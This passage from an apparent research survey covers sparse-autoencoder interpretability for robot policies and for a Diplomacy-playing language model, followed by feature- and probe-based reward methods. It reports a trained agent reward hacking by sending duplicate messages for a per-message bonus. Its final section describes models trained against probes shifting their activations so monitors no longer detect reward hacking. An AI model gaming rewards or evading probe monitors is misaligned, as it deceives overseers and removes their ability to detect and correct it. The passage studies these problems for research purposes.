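Jin and colleagues first tested whether a robot could still complete its tasks when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the policy's activations. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Even at layer 31, the best of the four layers they tried, it fell to 34.8%. Small errors can change which of the 256 values the model selects, and the arm often ended up barely moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept repeating the same action. With π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

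To avoid this damage, they left the original activations in place and added only the change caused by the edit:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

Here h is the policy's activations, z is the list of feature activations, z′ is the same list after the edit, and D is the decoder. Setting one feature to zero therefore subtracts only that feature's contribution.

The researchers chose features without naming them. Software found points where the gripper's path changed and grouped similar points into events. It then gave a high score to features whose activation spiked, rose or fell around an event. The method subtracts a feature's average activation, so a feature that stays at 10 throughout scores zero, while one that jumps from 0 to 4 when the gripper closes scores well. For comparison, the researchers also selected the features with the highest average activation and some random ones. They switched off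 one feature at a time for entire episodes.

| Part of the policy | Success, no edit | Event-linked feature off | Most active feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the link to events identifies features that matter more than their average activation suggests. In the action expert of π0.5, switching off any strongly active feature stops the robot from completing its task, so this failure doesn't support any particular interpretation of the feature. The effects also build up over an episode. On 12 tasks that π0.5 had completed from the same starting positions, switching off a feature at layer 17 for the last 30 steps left a success rate of 71.1%, compared with 16.7% when it was switched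 off throughout.

The features are also not specific to one task. On LIBERO-10, switching off an OpenVLA feature lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on the task used to select it and by 17.3 points on another task.

A further control casts doubt on whether the autoencoder is necessary. Jin and colleagues reduced a feature to 60% of its activation, then made changes of the same size along directions found by other methods. In the action expert of π0.5, weakening the feature lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%, while the change along a direction from principal component analysis lowered it to 79.5%. A random direction, chosen from 64 for its link to events, lowered it to 89%. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a measurable effect.

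The effect of editing feature 21 in layer 5 of the action expert depended heavily on the strength of the edit. Jin and colleagues chose this feature because its activation changed around events, and tested it on a task in which the robot puts a bowl on a stove. They multiplied the feature's activation by a constant and measured how high the robot lifted the bowl, using 30 new starting positions for each setting.

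| Feature 21 multiplied by | Change in highest lift | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

The drop of 14 cm is weak evidence that this is a "lift" feature, because switching off almost any strongly active feature in this layer makes the robot fail. The increase at 1.5 is small but is better evidence, because the lift was 2.2 cm higher than when the researchers amplified a random feature by the same factor. When they gave the robot an unrelated instruction, amplifying feature 21 did not raise the bowl any higher. The feature may therefore adjust a lift that is already under way, but it does not appear to start one.

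In a separate test, amplifying another feature raised the bowl by 6.1 cm without causing any failures. That feature came from the random comparison group, so the ranking by events had not selected it.

Jin and colleagues trained new autoencoders with 8,192 features on the action expert of π0.5 for tests on a physical arm. Weakening selected features at layer 17 moved the arm further from the chips named in the instruction. They could not reliably choose which colour the arm approached, and they limited the strength of their edits because strong ones had made the simulated arm unstable.

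### Features that point to the future

World-action models predict movements and also future camera images, or a compressed version of them. Some predict the images while the robot is working, and others only during training. Mai and colleagues asked whether predicting images affects the features. They classed features as memorized if they appear in a few particular episodes, reactive if they respond to the current stage of the task, and predictive if they relate to later states or movements.

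About 45 features per policy were labelled by hand, and a classifier trained on these labels used seven statistics, such as how many episodes a feature appears in, to label the rest. In the three vision-language-action models, at most 1.2% of active features were predictive. The share was highest in LingBot-VA, a world-action model that generates the next images before it acts, at 17% for activations that represent the current scene and 53.2% for those that represent the generated one.

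The difference fits the models' designs, but the labels are uncertain. The classifier learned the predictive category from at most 18 examples, all from world-action models. One of its main statistics measures how well a feature's direction matches later activations, but in a check on one model, reversing the time order hardly changed this score. The labels also varied with the benchmark. In LingBot-VA's activations for the current scene, 10.3% of features counted as memorized on LIBERO and 70.3% on RoboTwin.

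Mai and colleagues also tried to predict episode outcomes from summaries of the features. Leaving out the predictive features made predictions of success worse when the summaries came from the imagined scene or the movements, but slightly better when they came from the current scene. The researchers made no comparison with raw activations, and they describe their evidence as associative because they did not change any features.

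### Feature 480 and the moka pot

Rogers and colleagues ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 for 500 episodes, 51.6% of which succeeded. At each step, they averaged the layer 0 activations over the image and split them into 2,048 features, with 64 active at once. A linear classifier then predicted the outcome from the last 40 steps.

The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. On 95 episodes not used to fit the classifier, the autoencoder's features scored 0.81 and the raw activations 0.80, so the autoencoder kept the information useful for predicting failure but barely improved the predictions.

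A warning is only useful if it comes while the robot can still succeed. To find when success was no longer possible, Rogers and colleagues restored saved moments from failed episodes and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment with no successful continuations from it or any later tested moment. Before this point, the features scored 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. A sensitive alarm setting gave warning in time for 88% of failures but also set off the alarm in 64% of successful episodes. A stricter setting reduced these figures to 33% and 14%.

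Part of the forecast's accuracy may come from identifying the task. OpenVLA succeeded on 12% of attempts at the hardest task and 80% at the easiest. Ranking all 500 episodes only by their task's success rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70, close to the 0.71 that the features reached before the point of no return. Rogers and colleagues compared their classifier with a baseline that uses only elapsed time, but did not compare it with one that uses only the task.

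Jin and colleagues included a task baseline in a similar test on OpenVLA. On LIBERO-10, the task alone predicted success with a balanced accuracy of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Autoencoder features reached 0.79 and raw activations 0.89. This suggests that the activations carry information about success beyond the identity of the task, and that the autoencoder lost some of that information. However, these classifiers used averages over complete episodes, including the part after a failure.

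Rogers and colleagues then looked for single features that accompany failure. Of the 30 episodes in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. Three other features had the same failure rate, but all their episodes came from the hardest task, putting two moka pots on a stove, where about 26 of 30 attempts would fail anyway. Feature 480 is more interesting because its 30 episodes came from four tasks.

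In failed attempts at the moka pot task, the feature's activation rose sharply when the gripper reached the middle pot and stayed high while the arm remained there without lifting the pot. The feature more likely responds to the sight of the gripper at the pot than to the arm being stalled, because OpenVLA receives only the current picture and the instruction and so has no information about how long the arm has been in one place. The activation would stay high because the picture stays the same.

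To name features, software found the strongest lasting rise in each activation trace and passed video clips of that moment to a vision-language model. For feature 480 in this task, the model generated a description of a failed attempt to grasp the pot. A second model was given only the description and predicted which new clips would have high activation. It scored 0.56, compared with 0.50 with another feature's description. The gap was wider in a task with one moka pot, at 0.72 compared with 0.46. In a third task, the same feature was active during the ordinary movement of a mug towards a microwave.

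Across all 12 combinations of feature and task, the descriptions averaged 0.76 and the shuffled descriptions 0.58. The descriptions are therefore somewhat informative, but the one for feature 480 only weakly predicts when that feature is active. Nobody tested whether the feature contributes to the failed grasp by switching it off or amplifying it, so its role is unknown.

### Names that hold in new episodes

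Ahmed and colleagues reversed the order of naming by listing concepts before they looked at any features. The simulator could check each concept, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The feature kept its name only if it met the same standard in new episodes.

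For OpenVLA, the new episodes included unfamiliar starting positions and a task left out of every earlier step. Dozens of features kept their names at the new starting positions. None of the single neurons, raw coordinates, random directions or features of an untrained copy of OpenVLA received a name. On π0.5, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates.

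A feature's name usually fits when the feature is active, but the feature may be inactive in 95% of the cases the name describes. Linear probes missed fewer cases, as they did in the chess model. On a real robot arm, they could decode every concept from the activations of π0.5.

The result also depends on whether the activations are averaged before the autoencoder is trained. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a study by Aiden Swann and others concluded that most features in these policies are memorized, with fewer than one in 200 being general in OpenVLA. That study averaged each frame's activations into one vector. Ahmed and colleagues kept every position separate, so that averaging with hundreds of image patches would not obscure a feature for the coming movement.

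They then clamped single features at 1.5 times their highest normal value while OpenVLA worked on the task they had left out. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random activation directions barely changed that share. Activation directions fitted to labelled examples worked about as well as the features. This is good evidence that OpenVLA uses these features to move, but the test did not measure whether the arm completed the task.

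In π0.5, clamping one feature moved the arm the wrong way. The feature was reliably active when the policy was about to move the arm in the +x direction, but clamping it reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. When random features were clamped, the share was 48%. Directions from linear probes also pointed the wrong way, so the autoencoder was not the cause.

This might happen because the action expert refines its output in steps, each time computing a correction to its current draft of the movement. A feature that represents "the draft goes towards +x" would be active during such movements, but turning it up would make the network correct in the opposite direction. Ahmed and colleagues do not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the feature's name was accurate in new episodes but led to the wrong prediction about the effect of changing the feature.

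Another feature had a label too unreliable to use as its name. Clamping this feature moved the arm along +x at every step, and the success rate fell from 100% to zero.

### From an alarm to an explanation

Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to watch for failures. Their monitor recorded which features were active, for how long, and how often they switched on and off. A classifier turned this record into a risk score. They compared this monitor with one that used the raw activations in the same way.

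| Policy and task | AUROC, named features | AUROC, raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two monitors separated failures from successes about equally well. On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor using named features gave false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the other monitor, and its alarms typically came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. These scores are higher than those of Rogers and colleagues, but the task was easier because most alarms came after something had already gone wrong.

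On the real arm, both monitors' results were consistent with guessing. An operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of the failure.

Named features should be useful mainly because they can explain an alarm. In one failed attempt by OpenVLA to pick up a bowl, the features for closing the gripper activated several times, but no feature for a grasped bowl did. A language model summarized this record in a short note. The note suggests that the policy tried to close the gripper too early, which is more useful to know than a risk score.

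However, the notes usually gave the wrong type of failure. They matched the simulator in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a fixed rule applied to the same record matched in 16. On the real arm, they were right about 3 of the 8 checkable failures with the pot and lid. In several of the others, features for holding the lid were briefly active although the robot never grasped it.

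## Sparse autoencoders on a language model trained to play Diplomacy

The robot monitors flag and explain one failed episode at a time. A developer may also want to know how an agent's behaviour changed over the thousands of episodes in a training run. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a sparse autoencoder to study this in a language model learning to play Diplomacy.

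### A record too long to read

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control rival powers and compete for territories called supply centres. In the full-press version, they negotiate in free text between moves and can break their promises. The agent was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a language model with 235 billion parameters. It played by writing text and calling tools, for example to send a message, submit orders, write in a private diary or end a phase of the game.

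The agent received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 point for each one it lost. It also received 0.2 points for each centre above its starting number and 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases. The training algorithm, GRPO, collects 16 games under the same conditions and calculates each game's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the 16. This average replaces the critic's estimate.

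Yan and colleagues analysed two training runs of 25 steps each, with 128 games per step, or 6,400 games in all. Only one run improved the agent. Each game's record is about 50,000 tokens long, so the full set is roughly 320 million tokens. The main analysis used 900 games from the successful run.

### Features as labels for text

The autoencoder came from Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, not from the Diplomacy agent. Yan and colleagues ran the game records through the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and recorded which of about 262,000 features were active on each token. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025) had already used features this way to compare, group and search texts.

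The features therefore describe the text the agent wrote, not how its network chose a move. The same analysis would work on games between people. The attention profiles of Atari agents also followed changes over training, but they measured relevance inside the agent's own network. The advantage of using a separate model is that Gemma's weights never change, so a feature means the same thing at step 1 as at step 25.

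The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep only the activations on text the agent wrote, and leave out the instructions and the tools' replies.
2. Reduce each feature to one number per game, such as its highest or average activation.
3. Correlate this number with the training step and keep the features that rise or fall most.
4. Have a language model describe each feature from examples and rate from 1 to 5 how interesting it is.
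5. Discard features rated below 3, and have a language model group the rest by the behaviour they capture.

Yan and colleagues call the last step Meta-Autointerp and the groups Meta-Features. Each group becomes a hypothesis about training, such as "agents increasingly issue ultimatums". Grouping helps because a single feature often responds to just a few words. For example, the Meta-Feature for playing the part of Napoleon combines four features, including one for "empire" and one for royal titles, both of which rose sharply at step 13.

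The agent also learned to divide the map into "your area" and "my area", and to stop mid-reasoning to correct itself. Some changes looked like faults, such as garbled characters and messages that switched into French or Italian. Keyword counts confirmed several of these trends. Counting keywords takes much less computation than running an autoencoder, but someone must first think of what to look for, such as mentions of Napoleon.

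For comparison, Yan and colleagues had one language model summarise each game, then summarise the games from each step together. Another model proposed hypotheses from these summaries. This produced 14 hypotheses, mostly about behaviour that spans a whole game, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany, or proposing peace just before an attack. The summaries left out most of the details of wording that the features captured.

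### Tests by models and by people

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They found the Meta-Features clearer and more helpful than single features, and also rated the hypotheses from summaries highly.

A second test measured whether a hypothesis helps someone tell early play from late play. Three language models received two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five steps and one from the last five, and had to decide which came later. They answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. Thirty-two people took a similar test on 18 of the hypotheses.

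| Source of hypotheses | Significantly helped the language models | People scored above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Features | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The language models' results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose one excerpt in each pair for containing the behaviour. If the agent mentioned ships equally often throughout training, but the researchers chose a late excerpt because it mentioned ships, the false hint that such mentions increase would still lead to the right answer. The test therefore mainly checks whether a description matches the text, while the evidence of change over training comes from the correlations. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, features still improved accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points when they chose one.

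Short excerpts also put the summaries at a disadvantage. A 250-token excerpt is too short to show that an agent proposed peace and attacked a year later, so the low score does not mean these hypotheses were wrong.

People were right 48% of the time without a hypothesis. Their accuracy rose to 100% with the hypothesis about spheres of influence and to 83% with the one about imperial role-play. It fell to 20% with the one about foreign languages, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. Yan and colleagues conclude that features that seem interesting can be "worse than useless" to people.

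The figures for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. Each person answered at most five questions with a hypothesis, so each hypothesis received fewer than nine answers on average. The researchers also compared every hypothesis with the same overall baseline of 48%, so some of the differences may arise because some excerpts were easier than others. All three hypotheses about a behaviour becoming rarer scored 25% or less, perhaps because some people picked the excerpt that contained the behaviour when they should have picked the other one.

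### A better prompt and two discoveries

Yan and colleagues then used the hypotheses to improve an untrained Qwen3 model. They added ten of the behaviours, with three examples of each, to its instructions for playing France. Its average score rose by 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65.

They describe ten games with the additions and ten without, but their reported result (t = 2.91, p = 0.006) fits 20 games in each condition. With ten, the same averages and standard deviations give a t of about 2.06 and a p-value just above 0.05. The gain also cannot be credited to the autoencoder alone, because two of the ten behaviours, attacking Germany and taking risks, match hypotheses from the summaries. The 30 examples may have helped regardless of their headings, and one listed under bold openings recommends safe moves and avoiding early conflict. A control with randomly chosen excerpts from late training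 would show how much the hypotheses themselves contributed.

In the unsuccessful training run, reward stayed close to that of the successful run until step 9. Features distinguished the two runs' games from step 6, with an AUROC above 0.8. The main difference was in a feature for the tool that ends a phase, which only the model in the successful run learned to use properly. This early separation does not necessarily mean that the features could have predicted the failure, because the researchers already knew which run had failed, and any two runs may come to differ in some way.

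The features also exposed reward hacking, or collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend. Late in the successful run, the agent sent more and more duplicate messages, each worth 0.02 points. It also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both trends. Yan and colleagues suggest that a rewarded habit can spread to similar actions that earn no reward, though they saw this in only one run.

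### Credit for individual words

GRPO gives every token in a game the same advantage, so a pointless message in a won game gets as much credit as the one that secured an alliance. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to divide credit more finely. Zhao and colleagues worked on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the final answer, rather than games.

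Their autoencoder reads the activations of the model being trained, but its own weights stay fixed. The model writes eight answers to each question. For every token, the method measures how closely its features resemble those of the best-matching tokens in the other answers, and averages the similarity separately over right answers (s⁺) and wrong ones (s⁻). The token's score is

S = ρ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where ρ is 1 if half the answers are right and gets smaller as the split becomes less even. After standardising the scores to Ŝ, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the method adds them to the usual advantage:

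A(token) = A(answer) + 2Ŝ

If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer has a standardised advantage of about 0.58, ignoring a small bonus for formatting. A token with Ŝ = 1 then gets 2.58, and one with Ŝ = −1 gets −1.42, so training makes the second token less likely even though the answer was right.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

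| Model | Maths: GRPO | Maths: with SAEPO | Code: GRPO | Code: with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.56% | 38.68% | 8.47% | 9.11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.43% | 49.97% | 12.11% | 17.68% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.29% | 41.92% | 8.25% | 10.32% |

With GSPO, a related training algorithm, the gains were 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points in mathematics and 0.5 to 3.6 in programming. Most of these figures come from single runs. Zhao and colleagues repeated the mathematics training of the smallest model with three random seeds, and the gain averaged 3.3 points, well above the variation between seeds.

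Whether the gain depends on interpretable features is less certain. On the smallest model, using the raw activations instead gave 36.53%, about a third of the improvement. In another comparison, where all encoders were trained on the model's own mathematics answers, a sparse autoencoder reached 40.12% and one without the sparsity constraint reached 38.50%. Sparsity seems to help, but Zhao and colleagues did not try an autoencoder with random directions as a control.

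They did test whether mistakes change the scores. Introducing an error into a correct step, such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, while correcting an error raised it by only 0.16. The scores therefore partly reflect correctness, but they are also higher for vocabulary related to the topic. In geometry, features for "volume" and "spherical" scored high, while a feature for "if" scored low, although conditions are part of mathematical reasoning.

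*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes instead of an autoencoder. The probes estimate from a model's activations whether it has properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim, and this estimate is part of the reward. The complete system, which also detects doubtful claims and picks the best of 32 corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.

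### Do the features keep their meaning?

Training changes the activations that an autoencoder or probe reads, so a feature could gradually come to represent something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to change activations only modestly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single autoencoder on activations from a small language model at 13 stages of mathematics training. The changes were gradual, largest in the late layers and mostly limited to about ten features, many of them for formatting. But this method measures how active each feature is and assumes its direction is fixed, so it could miss a change in what the feature responds to.

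Zhao and colleagues checked their autoencoder after training and found that the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions had fallen only slightly, from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940 in mathematics. At least 94% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still among the top 1,000. *SAE-FD* (2026), which uses features to help a language model retain earlier skills, found similar stability under ordinary fine-tuning. Its autoencoder still explained about 90% of the variation in the activations after eight tasks.

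These checks show that the autoencoder still fits the activations, but not that each feature keeps its meaning. A feature for "volume" could start responding to other words without much effect on either measure. Zhao and colleagues also give no figures for a model trained with plain GRPO, which would separate the effect of training on features from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

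The most direct evidence comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, in which Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models against probes to avoid unwanted concepts, then checked whether probes could still detect them. In most settings, a newly trained linear probe could still find the concept. In some cases, the concept had moved to another direction, disappeared from the layer or survived only in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

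A model can lower a penalty for reward hacking by hacking less, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the hacking. If the gradient passes through the probe's score, training also pushes the model directly towards the second solution, and in the reward hacking experiments this made the original probe much less reliable. The original probe stayed largely reliable when its score was used only as a number in the reward.

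SAEPO also treats its feature scores as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient, so it resembles the safer case. But the model's activations still change between updates, and Fel and colleagues tested probes for unwanted concepts rather than credit for individual tokens. Prasad and colleagues reduce the risk further by computing the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. Training cannot change that copy's activations, but the trained model could still learn to write text that misleads the probe.
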